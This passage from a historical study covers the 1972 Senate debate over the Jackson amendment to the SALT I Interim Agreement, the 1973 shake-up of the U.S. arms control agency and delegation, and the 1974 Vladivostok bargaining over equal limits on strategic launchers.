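Fulbright wanted Congress to support further talks on the basis of equality, taking into account all relevant factors of quality and quantity. His seven co-sponsors included Mansfield, the Democratic majority leader, and four Republicans. One of the Republicans, John Sherman Cooper of Kentucky, told the Senate that the wording put the administration's own position into legislative form. He quoted Kissinger, Rogers and Moorer, who had each said that the number of launchers was too narrow a measure.

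Frank Church of Idaho compared the issue to the scales that gold miners once used. He said a fair test would weigh every American nuclear weapon that could strike the Soviet Union against every Soviet weapon that could strike the United States, but Jackson would count only certain American weapons. Church called this striving for "inequality in the name of equality". He also recalled a July 1971 interview with Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, who had repeatedly said that equality must govern any agreement. Both governments wanted equality, and the dispute was over which weapons to count.

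Jackson objected that "overall equality" had no fixed meaning. Senators had used it all summer to justify large Soviet advantages in missiles and submarines, arguing that American carriers, aircraft in Europe or better technology made up the difference. He also repeated that no treaty could guarantee a lead in technology.

Jackson made the stronger argument about language, because any agreement could pass Fulbright's test if its defenders listed enough compensating factors. But Church was more convincing on fairness, since a test that excludes weapons held by only one side will favour that side.

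### Symington's one word

Stuart Symington of Missouri then proposed a much smaller change, asking the Senate to strike "intercontinental" so that the clause would cover all "strategic forces", including the forward-based systems. He had been the first secretary of the Air Force and sat on both the Armed Services and Foreign Relations committees. He said he would vote for the amendment if the word was removed. Jacob Javits of New York said he would too, if one further small change was made, which Jackson later accepted.

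Symington argued that the Soviet Union would never sign a treaty that left out American aircraft within range of its cities. He said the United States had 14 first-line aircraft carriers, and that he had visited a base abroad where each pilot was assigned a specific town as his target. He asked why Congress spent billions on the planes if they added nothing to deterrence.

Jackson answered that very few of the aircraft in Europe, "perhaps a few tens", could survive a Soviet attack and reach Soviet targets. Most American nuclear warheads abroad were mines, artillery shells and air-defence weapons. The aircraft were mainly there to fight a conventional war, so a limit on them would weaken the defence of Europe. He also thought it dangerous to accept lower numbers at home in exchange for bases abroad that the United States might lose, as it had lost bases in France and Libya. He wanted NATO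 and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, to negotiate about such forces, so that the talks would also cover the Soviet medium bombers and shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe.

Symington asked whether, if vulnerability to attack disqualified the aircraft, Minuteman missiles that the SS-9 might destroy should also be left out of the count. The question was awkward for Jackson, who had his own fears about Minuteman. Jackson's argument about the allies was stronger, because two governments could hardly bargain away the defence of a dozen others without consulting them. Symington replied that the United States supplied and controlled the weapons and could consult its allies while it negotiated.

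Robert Taft of Ohio would have voted with Symington but withheld his vote to offset that of an absent colleague who would have voted against Symington. Four senators who voted with Symington later voted for the Jackson amendment anyway.

### Muskie's attempt to keep the options open

Muskie's amendment revived the phrase "overall equality" but kept the rest of Jackson's text. Muskie said he did not want to rule out Jackson's formula, and that overall equality might one day require rough equality in missiles, bombers and throw weight. But he wanted the negotiators to be free to consider other formulas.

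Muskie had also drafted a longer version that listed the factors to weigh, including warheads, accuracy, throw weight, reliability, geography and survivability. Jackson attacked the list as impossible to apply. He asked how anyone would negotiate a freeze on survivability or check the "technical reliability" of Soviet missiles. The question was fair, since satellites could not check reliability. But Muskie had offered the list to help judge whether a treaty was balanced, and a senator can weigh reliability without setting a limit on it.

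Muskie also argued that if the policy of Jackson's supporters had governed the first talks, there would be no agreement. He said the logical course was to vote against the Interim Agreement instead of trying to write the next one on the Senate floor. Jackson's supporters did not answer this argument. Pastore, who argued with Muskie longest, was willing to accept the agreement because it was temporary.

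### The changes that Jackson accepted

Javits and Charles Mathias of Maryland, both Republicans, objected to a phrase about research "leading to a prudent strategic posture" because it implied that the country did not have one under Nixon. They proposed "as required by" instead, and Jackson agreed at once. They wanted to protect the president's record, but the new wording also changed the meaning slightly, since a programme "required by" a prudent posture has a stopping point, unlike one "leading to" it. Both men then voted against the amendment.

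Cranston and Taft added the words "under present world conditions" to the same clause, to express hope that the need for such spending would pass. Later they added a separate section in which Congress called the agreements preliminary steps and urged the president to seek Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (SART) with the Soviet Union, China and other countries. Cranston said people seemed to have forgotten that the basic goal was to reduce arms.

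The last change gave Jackson's allies the most trouble. Edward Brooke wanted Congress to declare that neither country should develop weapons that "might be construed as having a first strike potential". He was thinking of the hard-target warheads that the Pentagon had promoted in August. Gordon Allott, a Colorado Republican, asked who would decide whether a weapon fit that description. If the Soviet government could, he said, it would have a veto over American weapons.

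Pastore suggested dropping the disputed words and opposing only the development of "a first strike potential". Jackson backed this version, Brooke accepted it, and the Senate agreed without a roll call. The compromise passed easily because it was vaguer, and Allott and Brooke had just disagreed about which missiles had such a potential. Brooke had already won the practical point, since House and Senate negotiators on the military procurement bill had removed the warhead money, which Allott put at $20 million.

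### Who voted for the Jackson amendment

Voteview classes the roll call as a key vote of that Congress. The Congressional Record lists the names without party labels. The following division sorts them by party, and the Democrats also by region.

| | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 30 | 11 |
| Democrats from the eleven former Confederate states | 15 | 1 |
| Other Democrats | 10 | 23 |
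| Independent (Harry Byrd Jr. of Virginia) | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 56 | 35 |

The Republicans include James Buckley, whom New York had elected as a Conservative. Democrats voted 25 to 24 for the amendment, but those from outside the South opposed it by more than two to one. Fulbright was the only Southern Democrat to vote against it. Eight of the eleven Republican opponents came from New England, New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Among the Democratic leaders, Mansfield voted against the amendment and his deputy, Robert Byrd of West Virginia, voted for it.

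Nine senators did not vote. Seven of them had made their positions known, four for the amendment and three, including George McGovern, against. Their votes would have made the result 60 to 38.

### Votes to end the delay

Percy had voted for Fulbright's substitute and for the Symington and Muskie amendments. He disliked what he called subtle insinuations that the agreements had harmed American security, and he would have preferred to approve the agreement without additions. But Nixon did not object to Jackson's amendment, and the administration needed to prepare for the next talks. He suggested that the Senate accept it "and get on with the business".

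Saxbe had brought an amendment of his own but decided not to offer it. He thought Jackson's text was a premature commitment and compared it to the Gulf of Tonkin resolution of 1964, in which Congress gave President Johnson broad authority to use force in Vietnam. He voted for Jackson's amendment "reluctantly", so that the Senate could move on.

The margin for Jackson's amendment made Senate opinion look more decided than it was. Seven senators voted for it after supporting at least one of the three proposals to broaden its text. Five of them had supported only one proposal, Saxbe had supported Fulbright's and Muskie's, and Percy had supported all three.

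The amendment would still have passed by 49 to 42 if all seven had voted no, and by 48 to 43 if Taft had also voted no.

### Hollings, who wanted more than a request

Hollings voted for the Jackson amendment and then against the agreement, and found nothing inconsistent in this. He said that by adopting the amendment, the Senate had admitted that the agreement was bad. He voted for the amendment to make the best of it.

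He applied the rules of contract law to the agreement. A court will generally not let a party change the terms of a written contract by pointing to things outside it. He argued that the administration was doing this when it justified unequal numbers of missiles by citing bombers and MIRVs, which the agreement did not cover. The Soviet Union had promised nothing about those weapons and could catch up. He had voted for the ABM Treaty, which limited both sides equally.

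Hollings told the Senate that the Joint Chiefs had not seen the agreement before Nixon accepted it. This is misleading, given the Chiefs' telephone calls of 25 May, though they had worked from what Haig read or described to them. Hollings was right that Nixon was now defending what he had once opposed. He read out a 1968 campaign speech in which Nixon said that the doctrine of mere "parity" had done the country "incalculable damage".

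The Senate approved the resolution 88 to 2. The other opponent was James Allen of Alabama, who had also voted for the Jackson amendment and had opposed the ABM Treaty in August. Barry Goldwater of Arizona would have voted no as well but withheld his vote to balance that of an absent supporter. Buckley, who had also opposed the treaty, voted yes.

Muskie's logic therefore persuaded very few people. Almost everyone who thought the Interim Agreement too unequal to repeat was willing to live with it for five years. The amendment made this easier for some. Harry Byrd said he doubted whether he could have supported the agreement without it, and Pastore gave his vote for the amendment as one reason for supporting the agreement. But the resolution needed only a simple majority, and nobody in the debate named enough doubtful senators to threaten it. The White House's endorsement of the amendment probably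 helped more to end the argument than to secure the votes needed for approval.

### From the Senate to the statute book

The Senate passed the House's resolution, H.J. Res. 1227, instead of its own, but replaced the House's text with the Senate's amended text, according to Voteview. Six of the seven members it appointed to negotiate with the House, including Fulbright, had just voted against the Jackson amendment. Muskie said openly that he hoped the negotiators would accept the House's cleaner text.

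The House ended that hope on 25 September, when it accepted the Senate's changes by 308 to 4. Nixon signed the resolution on 30 September as Public Law 92-448. The law begins with a passage Congress took from the Moscow declaration of Basic Principles, under which "efforts to obtain unilateral advantage" are inconsistent with peaceful relations. This passage seems to have been Mansfield's contribution, adopted earlier with one dissenting vote. Jackson's request for limits no lower than the Soviet ones comes later in the same law.

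## New negotiators and a smaller arms control agency in 1973

Gerard Smith opened the second round of strategic arms talks in Geneva on 21 November 1972, seven weeks after the SALT I agreements entered into force. By early January he had left the government. Nixon divided Smith's two jobs between two men, and the administration cut the budget of the arms control agency Smith had run by about a third. Jackson picked the general who would represent the Joint Chiefs at the talks.

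### Smith's two jobs

Smith had been both chief negotiator and director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, so he had his own staff while he negotiated. The 1961 law that created the agency made its director the president's principal adviser on arms control.

Smith also had unusual access to Nixon. Thomas Graham, a lawyer at the agency, recalled in a 2001 interview that Smith had 46 private meetings with the president in 48 months, and that no other director had more than three or four. But Kissinger saw Smith as a rival. In *ACDA*, a short history of the agency, Michael Krepon judges that Smith knew the subject at least as well as Kissinger did.

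After the signing in Moscow, Smith briefed reporters and declined some questions because the answers were classified. According to Graham, Kissinger arrived, pushed in front of Smith, said he was under no such restriction and answered the questions himself. Graham thought this public humiliation ensured that Smith would be gone by the end of the year. The agency's staff had always stood when Smith entered their large meetings, but they stopped after that day.

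Smith's last session in Geneva produced little except a charter for the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body that would handle questions about how the two countries were carrying out the agreements. Graham dates Smith's resignation to 31 December, while the State Department's list, *Director of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, gives 4 January 1973 as the end of his appointment.

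U. Alexis Johnson, a career diplomat and the under secretary of state for political affairs, became chief negotiator and held the post until 1977. Fred Iklé, a political scientist, took over the arms control agency on 10 July 1973, according to the Office of the Historian. By then the agency had gone six months without a confirmed director, while the next treaty was being developed elsewhere.

| | Before | After |
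|---|---|---|
| Chief negotiator | Gerard Smith | U. Alexis Johnson |
| Director of the agency | Gerard Smith | Fred Iklé |
| Joint Chiefs' representative | Royal Allison | Edward Rowny |
| Agency budget | $10 million | $6.6 million |
| Agency money for outside research | $2 million | $500,000 |
| Agency staff | 230 | about 180 |

### What the agency lost

The budget figures come from the journalist Luther Carter's article *Arms Control Agency* (1973), published in *Science* that May. He noted that Nixon was requesting $4.2 billion more in military spending at the same time. The $3.4 million saved at the agency was less than a thousandth of that increase, so saving money is a poor explanation for the cut.

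In *Subtraction by Addition*, the historian Henry Maar counts 50 staff dismissals, in addition to the removal of Smith and 14 senior colleagues. The senior officials who left included Spurgeon Keeny, the assistant director for science and technology, who had worked on arms control under four administrations. The White House also asked all 15 members of the agency's advisory committee to resign, including its chairman, John McCloy, and Dean Rusk, a former secretary of state.

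Nixon's press secretary, Ziegler, announced that the agency would do research and staff work instead of leading negotiations. It still led the American side in the multilateral disarmament talks at Geneva, and one of its officials, Sidney Graybeal, sat on the SALT team. Carter noted that an agency confined to giving advice needed its own research. The Pentagon had played down advances in distinguishing underground nuclear tests from earthquakes, which affected whether a test ban could work.

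Many arms control specialists also disliked the choice of Johnson. The columnist Marquis Childs, whose article is in the Congressional Record for 1973, reported their complaint that Johnson had been "in the lap" of the Joint Chiefs for ten years.

They were more relieved than angry about Iklé, because they had feared someone with no qualifications. He came from the Rand Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, where he ran the social science department. He had never held a senior government post or negotiated a treaty, whereas Smith had been an assistant secretary of state. Carter took this as a sign that the White House wanted the agency to become a kind of think tank. In January 1973 Iklé had published an article in *Foreign Affairs* rejecting the idea that deterrence had to rest on "the mass killing of people". Nixon held a similar view, and Carter objected to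 it on the same grounds that critics had objected to the hard-target warheads.

The White House consulted Jackson before nominating Iklé, who had been a consultant to one of Jackson's subcommittees, and Jackson endorsed him warmly. Graham, who became the agency's deputy general counsel in this period, credits Iklé with regaining its funding and eventually restoring it to its proper place, although some people there had believed that Jackson or Kissinger expected him to put an end to it.

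### How Rowny got a job he did not want

The Joint Chiefs had chosen their own representative for SALT I. In WGBH's *Strategic Arms Limitation*, an officer who is evidently Allison recalls that when the White House asked for a military member of the delegation, "they sent my name forward." Allison had since contradicted Jackson in hearings about the danger to the Minuteman missiles, and Graham thinks Allison lost his job because of this.

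Lieutenant General Edward Rowny had spent a year and a half preparing for negotiations on reducing conventional forces in Europe. In *Engineer Memoirs*, a series of interviews with an Army historian, Rowny (1995) said that when he returned to Washington to show Admiral Moorer the final plans, he found Moorer preoccupied with SALT. Jackson, Rowny's friend of some twenty years, had made a deal with Kissinger that let Jackson name the Chiefs' representative, and he had named Rowny.

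Moorer wanted an admiral for the job. He told Rowny that he ran the Joint Chiefs and would pick his own man, and that anyone else would get the job "over my dead body". He then went to tell Jackson and Kissinger the same. The next day he told Rowny, "I'm dead." Nixon had already approved the arrangement. Moorer's candidate, whom Graham names as Admiral Tom Davies, became an assistant director of the arms control agency.

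Rowny tried to avoid the SALT post because he thought the European talks were more important and hoped for a fourth star, which the post did not carry. The Army's acting chief told him that he could get out of it only by resigning from the service. When Rowny appealed to Jackson, the senator lectured him on duty and promised to see that he got the promotion anyway. Rowny took the job. Jackson's influence had put him on the delegation over the objections of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, but when Jackson later proposed him for a fourth star, the secretary of state vetoed it.

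This account comes from Rowny, who got the post, and he recorded it more than twenty years later. It is still convincing because he had nothing to gain by describing himself as a senator's nominee whom his own chairman did not want, and because Moorer told WGBH the same basic story in 1986.

### What Rowny could do inside the delegation

Rowny's formal duty was to advise Johnson on military matters and keep the Chiefs informed. All members of the delegation sent their own departments private messages, known as backchannels. After a few years, the rules required them to show each message to the chief negotiator before sending it.

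According to Graham, who joined the delegation as its lawyer in late 1974, Rowny had another route to Jackson. He took extensive notes in the secure conference room on what each American delegate argued, what the Soviet side was doing and where policy was heading. He sent what he thought appropriate to his assistant in Washington, Colonel Sam Watson, who passed it to his friend Richard Perle, Jackson's aide, and Perle gave it to Jackson. The senator, who might vote on the treaty, could thus learn which officials were willing to compromise, and on what, while the government was still deciding its position. He could then object before the American side made an offer, when an objection would have the most effect.

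Graham's colleagues knew from the start that Rowny was Jackson's man, but learned of this route only years later. Graham believes that Jackson's side used it to try to destroy the treaty. Graham worked hard for that treaty, and his account is hostile to Jackson's side. In his own account of the job, Rowny says he reported to the Chiefs and does not mention reporting to Jackson.

Private informants were common in these talks. Graham says that an official close to Kissinger asked him to report on the delegation by ordinary telephone, because the Pentagon recorded calls on the secure line. In 1969, Nixon had wanted Paul Nitze to join the SALT I delegation and report directly to him about any adverse developments. Maar writes that Nitze refused to report privately and would serve only as a member of Smith's team. Rowny's information, by contrast, went to Congress, where the administration would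 later need votes.

Rowny's other advantage was his long tenure. He served from 1973 until June 1979, under three presidents, while the other departments changed their representatives every year or two. Jackson's support was not the only reason he stayed. When Rowny decided to leave in 1976, General George Brown, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, talked him out of it, partly by offering him a larger role. Under President Carter, Rowny attended National Security Council meetings with the chairman, and he thought he knew more about White House thinking than the chief negotiator did.

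By his account, he usually lost arguments to the State Department and the arms control agency, and the White House mostly overruled the Chiefs when they backed him. But when he told the chairman and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance in December 1978 that he could not support the emerging treaty, both asked him to stay because his resignation would embarrass the administration. He retired when the negotiators finished the text and became one of the Senate's main witnesses against the treaty.

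### Jackson's price, or what the White House already wanted

Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official who lost his place on the delegation, gave the fullest version of the charge against Jackson in his memoirs. A researcher at the National Security Archive, a private institute that collects declassified records, quotes the passage in a blog post, *cleaning house* (2010). By Garthoff's account, Nixon and Jackson made a bargain in the White House Rose Garden. Nixon would accept a version of the equality amendment, replace the delegation and weaken the agency. Jackson would support the SALT agreements and the Trident submarine, which he had threatened to block. Jackson also got one of the two Trident bases for Washington State, though the Navy had wanted to put it in California.

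Jackson's threat against Trident seems odd, since his amendment called for vigorous modernization, but it was credible. The faster Trident schedule had survived in the Senate by only eight votes, so he would have needed to win over very few colleagues.

Garthoff, Moorer and Rowny all describe a trade, but they disagree about what Jackson gave in return. Moorer said it was "his support". Rowny thought it was support for the ABM Treaty, which passed with 28 more votes than it needed. None of them says he was present when the parties made the deal. Rowny and Moorer describe it as covering one appointment, while Garthoff extends it to the whole delegation and the agency.

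*SALT II*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history, gives a forward-looking motive. The next agreement would have to get through the Senate as a treaty, and senior officials feared that liberal Democrats would weaken their bargaining position with the Soviet Union by cutting defence spending. They regarded Jackson, a liberal on domestic policy who favoured large defence budgets, as the key figure. This explanation fits the timing better than a simple reward for votes. By the winter Nixon had everything he needed from Jackson on SALT I and could have broken his word without harming those agreements. He kept it, presumably because he would need Jackson again.

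Jackson wanted the agency out of the talks and, Carter reported in 1973, was quite open about it. He believed that arms control officials had a selfish bureaucratic interest in reaching agreements and therefore should not run the negotiations. Maar writes that Jackson pressed Nixon for the purge, but dates this to a year after the amendment, which is too late to explain Smith's departure.

The White House had its own, older reasons for the changes. Maar traces Nixon's distrust of Smith to 1969, when Smith began to press for arms talks without political conditions and for a ban on MIRVs. Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Gerard C. Smith*, describes a tape of 18 February 1971 on which Kissinger and Nixon discuss a newspaper column about SALT, and Kissinger assumes that the leak came from Smith or his agency. The Christian Science Monitor's *25 years in arms control's bureaucratic trenches* blames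 Nixon, who considered arms controllers a suspect group. Graham, asked about Nixon's hostility, answered, "It wasn't Nixon. It was Kissinger." He thought Kissinger acted out of rivalry with Smith and a wish to please Jackson. Nixon was also replacing officials throughout the government after his re-election, so the agency would probably have lost some people in any case.

The documents do not settle who was responsible for the changes. The researcher spent days in Nixon's papers and found very little. A November 1972 memorandum about the changes mentions Jackson as well as Kissinger and Haig, but its attachment is missing, and the researcher suspects that someone destroyed other records. William Foster, the arms control agency's first director, told Carter at the time that he was horrified and that nobody seemed to know who was responsible.

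The evidence of Jackson's influence is strongest for Rowny, whom he chose. Smith would very likely have left without any pressure from Jackson, given how Kissinger had treated him. Jackson publicly favoured separating the two posts, which also suited the White House, since it had been taking the real negotiating away from Smith for two years. The evidence is weakest on the budget and the dismissals. Garthoff includes the weakening of the agency in the bargain, but he was one of those removed, and no surviving document shows Jackson asking for a particular cut. Jackson probably gave Nixon and Kissinger a reason to be thorough about changes they were already inclined to make.

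The changes were a questionable move for Kissinger. As long as Smith's agency argued for stricter limits on weapons and the Pentagon for looser ones, Kissinger could offer Nixon a position between them. Garthoff thought that Jackson and his allies understood this, and that by weakening the agency they made it "ultimately impossible" for Kissinger to manoeuvre. With the agency diminished, Kissinger became the natural target for anyone who thought the United States was conceding too much. According to Garthoff, he later expressed some regret about the changes.

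## What the equality rule did to the next agreements, 1974 to 1979

Seven weeks after signing the Jackson amendment into law, Nixon approved orders for the delegation that Smith took to Geneva in November 1972. The delegation was to seek a permanent agreement with equal totals of missiles and bombers, and with equality in ICBMs and throw weight. Nixon might have given the same orders without the amendment, since the Joint Chiefs had pressed for equal numbers of missile launchers in 1969 and his own proposal of August 1970 had set the same total for each side. The amendment mattered more two years later, when Brezhnev offered an unequal bargain. Kissinger thought the United States could safely accept it but advised against doing so because of how Americans would react.

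### Equal totals or offsetting advantages

American officials first had to decide what they wanted to equalize. In March 1973 Kissinger asked whether equality meant equal ability to strike first, to strike back or to destroy the other country, or equal numbers of launchers and warheads. The simplest answer was equal aggregates, one ceiling on missiles and bombers for both sides, with each free to choose its own mix. Officials considered ceilings of about 2,200 (the American level), 2,500 (the Soviet level) and 1,500. Kissinger expected the Soviet level to be the easiest to negotiate but doubted that Congress would pay to build up to it. He also doubted that the Soviet Union would scrap missiles to come down to the American level.

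The Chiefs supported equal aggregates partly because they had given up on anything better. Poole's *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1973–1976* prints a memorandum that Moorer gave Kissinger for Nixon in March 1973. Moorer wrote that the United States could not get the Soviets to dismantle their largest missiles or to keep MIRVs off them. "We simply cannot get there from here," he wrote, and he thought an equal total was more realistic. In May he told Kissinger that he would much rather have equal totals, "even at the 2500 level", than an agreement that gave the Soviet Union more launchers. Admiral Zumwalt preferred 2,000 because he saw little chance that Congress would fund an American build-up to 2,500.

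Kissinger was more interested in offsetting advantages, with the Soviet Union keeping more launchers if the United States kept more missiles with MIRVs. In the spring of 1973 he favoured banning any further MIRVs on land-based missiles, which would have left the United States with 350 MIRVed missiles on land and the Soviet Union with none. Moorer and William Clements, the deputy secretary of defense, feared that a MIRV freeze would become the whole agreement and leave the launcher totals unequal. Kissinger complained to Nixon of "a massive problem with the Chiefs and Clements". After the Soviet Union began testing MIRVs that summer, a freeze that would have denied it any on land was no longer realistic.

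In the first half of 1974, the two governments negotiated over how large the American lead in MIRVed missiles should be. Brezhnev suggested 1,100 for the United States and 1,000 for the Soviet Union, along with a three-year extension of the Interim Agreement. At the Moscow summit that summer, Nixon offered a two-year extension with limits of 1,100 and 700, and Brezhnev refused. The Soviet leaders accepted the idea of offsetting advantages, but only with a much smaller American lead than Washington wanted.

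Schlesinger sided with the Chiefs against Kissinger, though he thought equal totals solved only part of the problem. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's history, he told Ford, who became president in August 1974, that equal totals would produce "arms balance" but that "arms stability" also required control over throw weight. The new heavy Soviet missile, the SS-18, could carry about eight times the payload of a Minuteman III. Schlesinger calculated that accurate Soviet warheads could leave only 100 of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles intact. Kissinger and William Colby, the director of central intelligence, replied that American submarines and bombers would survive. Schlesinger did not dispute this, but he wanted a president to be able to order a small, precise strike, and he thought only the land-based missiles were suited to that.

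At a Pentagon breakfast on 30 August, Kissinger asked whether the United States could let the Soviets have more launchers in return for having more MIRVed launchers itself. Schlesinger answered that MIRVs "are a lot of crap" unless the missiles carrying them also had accuracy and throw weight.

They also disagreed about what would make Moscow bargain. Kissinger thought American leverage came from weapons under development, such as Trident and the B-1, and that some of them would eventually have to be limited. Schlesinger wanted to threaten a large build-up, and said that Congress had never refused money for strategic weapons. The value of an equal ceiling depended on which of them was right, because a ceiling above the American level only allowed the United States to build more, and Congress would have to decide whether to do so.

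After Ford met Brezhnev, Jackson complained that the agreed ceilings were too high and called for a much lower equal limit of about 1,700 launchers. Pentagon officials had drafted a proposal at that level in July 1974. The Soviet Union had little reason to agree to the proposal, because it would have cut several hundred Soviet launchers and kept the SS-18 out of service, while the United States gave up only some older weapons.

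### The terms at Vladivostok

In October 1974 Ford's advisers narrowed the choice to four options. The Chiefs preferred the simplest, which allowed each side 2,500 missiles and bombers, falling to 2,000. Another would have allowed the United States 2,000 and the Soviet Union 2,200 by 1985, but with 1,300 MIRVed missiles for the United States and 1,050 for the Soviet Union. Kissinger advised Ford to reject the Pentagon's case for absolute equality because he did not believe that Congress, the public or the allies had "such a simplistic view of the strategic balance".

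Brezhnev then offered unequal limits of 2,400 launchers for the Soviet Union and 2,200 for the United States, with the difference compensating for British and French submarine missiles. The United States could rise to 2,400 in the tenth and last year of the agreement, although Brezhnev expected it not to use that right. Kissinger told Ford that American plans came to only 1,976: 1,000 ICBMs, 496 Poseidon missiles, 240 Trident missiles and 240 B-1 bombers. He argued that reaching even 2,200 would mean keeping obsolete weapons or buying unnecessary ones, and that the Soviet Union could not turn 200 extra launchers into a meaningful advantage. He still advised Ford to press for equal numbers, "given the adverse political reaction you might suffer."

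This advice is the best evidence that the amendment, or at least the opinion behind it, changed American policy. Only weeks earlier, Kissinger had trusted Congress and the public to understand an unequal agreement.

Ford's counter-offer would have made the totals equal only at the end. Until 1983, the United States would have stayed 200 launchers below the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union 200 MIRVed missiles below the United States. Ford and Brezhnev met near Vladivostok, on the Soviet Pacific coast, on 23 and 24 November and agreed to simpler terms.

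| | Ford's offer, November 1974 | Agreed at Vladivostok |
|---|---|---|
| US missiles and bombers, until 1983 | 2,200 | 2,400 |
| Soviet missiles and bombers, until 1983 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| US missiles with MIRVs, until 1983 | 1,320 | 1,320 |
| Soviet missiles with MIRVs, until 1983 | 1,120 | 1,320 |
| Both sides in the last two years | 2,400 and 1,320 | 2,400 and 1,320 |
| New heavy ICBMs | 180 | No new limit |
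| New strategic bombers | 250 | No limit |
| Missiles on Trident-type submarines | 288 | No limit |

The terms were to last from October 1977, when the Interim Agreement expired, until the end of 1985. Neither side could build new fixed silos for ICBMs.

Brezhnev gave up the higher total that the Soviet Union had held since 1972. He also dropped his demands to count forward-based systems and to be compensated for the British and French missiles. Ford gave up the attempt to cut the heavy Soviet missiles or limit throw weight. The Soviet Union kept its 300-odd large silos, as under SALT I, and could fill them with SS-18s. Ford also gave up any lead in the permitted number of MIRVed missiles.

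When Ford's advisers met on 2 December, Kissinger boasted that the agreement left out the American aircraft in Europe, which could do a lot of damage to the Soviet Union in a first strike. Schlesinger interrupted, "I hope you will not use that argument publicly." For two years American officials had been telling the Soviets that those aircraft were not strategic weapons.

Schlesinger was content with the result. He regretted that it did not limit throw weight, but pointed out that the United States could build up its own if it needed to.

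### Did a constraint at home help abroad?

The political scientist Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes international bargaining as a game on two levels, in which negotiators must agree with a foreign government and then win approval at home. Putnam called the range of agreements that would win approval at home the "win-set". A deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make one more likely. A small win-set can still help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that the legislature will never accept the other side's terms. But it also increases the risk that the win-sets will not overlap and the talks will collapse.

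The events of autumn 1974 seem to fit the hopeful half of Putnam's theory. Within a month Brezhnev went from offering an unequal total to accepting an equal one, after the Americans had concluded that they could not win support for the unequal version. The Soviet concession on forward-based systems was probably the larger gain. The Soviets had wanted to count these systems since 1970, and the amendment's supporters had said publicly that the Senate would not accept this.

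But Brezhnev got something in return for giving up the 200 launchers. Ford's offer would have limited the Soviet Union to 1,120 MIRVed missiles until 1983 and to 180 new heavy missiles. The final terms dropped both limits, along with limits on American bombers and Trident missiles that were slightly above what the United States planned to build. It is not clear whether Brezhnev insisted on removing them or Ford let them go for simplicity. Either way, the United States gained the right to 200 launchers it did not plan to build, but lost a restriction on weapons the Soviet Union certainly planned to build.

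Putnam's theory is therefore more useful for explaining the bargaining than for judging the benefit of the result. A constraint at home helps a negotiator win what people there insist on. Jackson's amendment called for equal limits, and Ford got them. If Congress had insisted on fewer heavy missiles, Ford would have had a stronger reason to hold out on the issue that worried Schlesinger, although he might then have failed to reach an agreement.

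The strongest doubt about the two-level explanation is that Brezhnev may have accepted equal totals for reasons unrelated to the Senate. He wanted an agreement with a new president, and he may have thought them a small concession once his own MIRV programme was free to grow. The American records show that Kissinger feared the Senate, but not that Brezhnev did.

### Equality at a high number

Muskie had warned in 1972 that a demand for matching numbers might lead both sides to build up to parity. The Vladivostok ceiling of 2,400 seems to support his warning when compared with Kissinger's count of American plans, which it exceeded by 424, but the support is weaker when the ceiling is compared with the forces of the time. In October 1972 the Chiefs had expected the United States to deploy 2,146 missiles and bombers and the Soviet Union 2,558. The ceiling was slightly above the midpoint of 2,352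 and would have required a modest Soviet cut.

The ceiling on MIRVed missiles was a better example of what Muskie feared. The United States planned to have 1,286 MIRVed missiles: 550 Minuteman IIIs, 496 Poseidons and 240 Tridents. A limit of 1,320 therefore stopped nothing the Pentagon had planned, and it gave the Soviet Union, which had barely begun, the same allowance. In *Vladivostok and Beyond* (1975), Firmage and Henry calculated that the Soviet Union could go from 1,410 warheads on its silo-based missiles to 6,700 or more. They wanted both countries to phase out land-based missiles because those were the ones each side could threaten to destroy.

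Equality came with high numbers because the side that is ahead has to give up more to reach a common ceiling, and more still if the ceiling is low. When Jimmy Carter took office in 1977, he tested how much the Soviet Union would give up. Rearden and Foulks, in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1977–1980*, describe the "deep cuts" plan that Secretary of State Vance took to Moscow that March. The administration had in mind a ceiling of 1,800 to 2,000, with 1,100 to 1,200 MIRVed missiles. The United States would also have given up the planned MX, a large new ICBM, in return for the loss of some existing heavy Soviet missiles. Brezhnev called the American offers one-sided and rejected them within two days. The Chiefs had expected this and had advised Carter to build on Vladivostok.

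In 1972 Symington had made a more definite forecast than Muskie, saying that the Soviet Union would never sign a treaty that left out the American aircraft within range of its cities. He was wrong, since Brezhnev agreed to leave them out in 1974 and signed a treaty on that basis in 1979. But Symington was right that the subject would not go away. In February 1975 the Soviet delegation proposed a draft treaty that linked any later reductions to cuts in forward-based systems.

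### Backfire, cruise missiles and the gaps in the rule

Ford and Brezhnev hoped to finish a treaty in 1975. They failed because an equal limit made it very important which weapons counted towards it, and the Vladivostok terms had left that open for two weapons.

The first was a new Soviet bomber that the West called the Backfire. Soviet officials said it was for targets on the edges of Europe and Asia. American intelligence thought it could bomb the United States and land in Cuba. The second was the long-range cruise missile, in which the United States was years ahead. The Soviet side wanted to count each air-launched one towards the 2,400 ceiling. It calculated that a B-52 could carry 12 and a B-1 could carry 32, and that the United States could therefore have as many as 11,000 warheads outside the ceiling.

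American intelligence expected 375 Backfires by 1985. If none of them counted, the Soviet Union could have 16 percent more bombers and missiles than the treaty appeared to allow. Jackson's amendment did not specify which weapons to count, so its supporters could call a treaty that left out the Backfire unequal even though both ceilings were the same. But counting the Backfire would invite the Soviets to ask about the FB-111, an American bomber with similar abilities, and then about the aircraft in Europe.

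At Helsinki in the summer of 1975, Ford told Brezhnev what American experts believed the Backfire could do. Brezhnev, visibly shaken, took a short recess and came back angry. "Your figures are wrong," he said, and Ford answered that he had to use them.

Schlesinger privately regarded the Backfire as a political problem. His department had concluded that the bomber was designed mainly for targets near the Soviet Union, and he was willing to trade it against other weapons. Donald Rumsfeld, who replaced him in November 1975, told his colleagues that Congress would reject any agreement that did not restrict the aircraft. He later warned Ford against giving away so much that the Senate would refuse a treaty for lack of "simplicity or symmetry or equity". This is the other half of Putnam's argument, since Brezhnev would not count the Backfire, the Pentagon believed that the Senate would insist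 on it, and no text could satisfy both.

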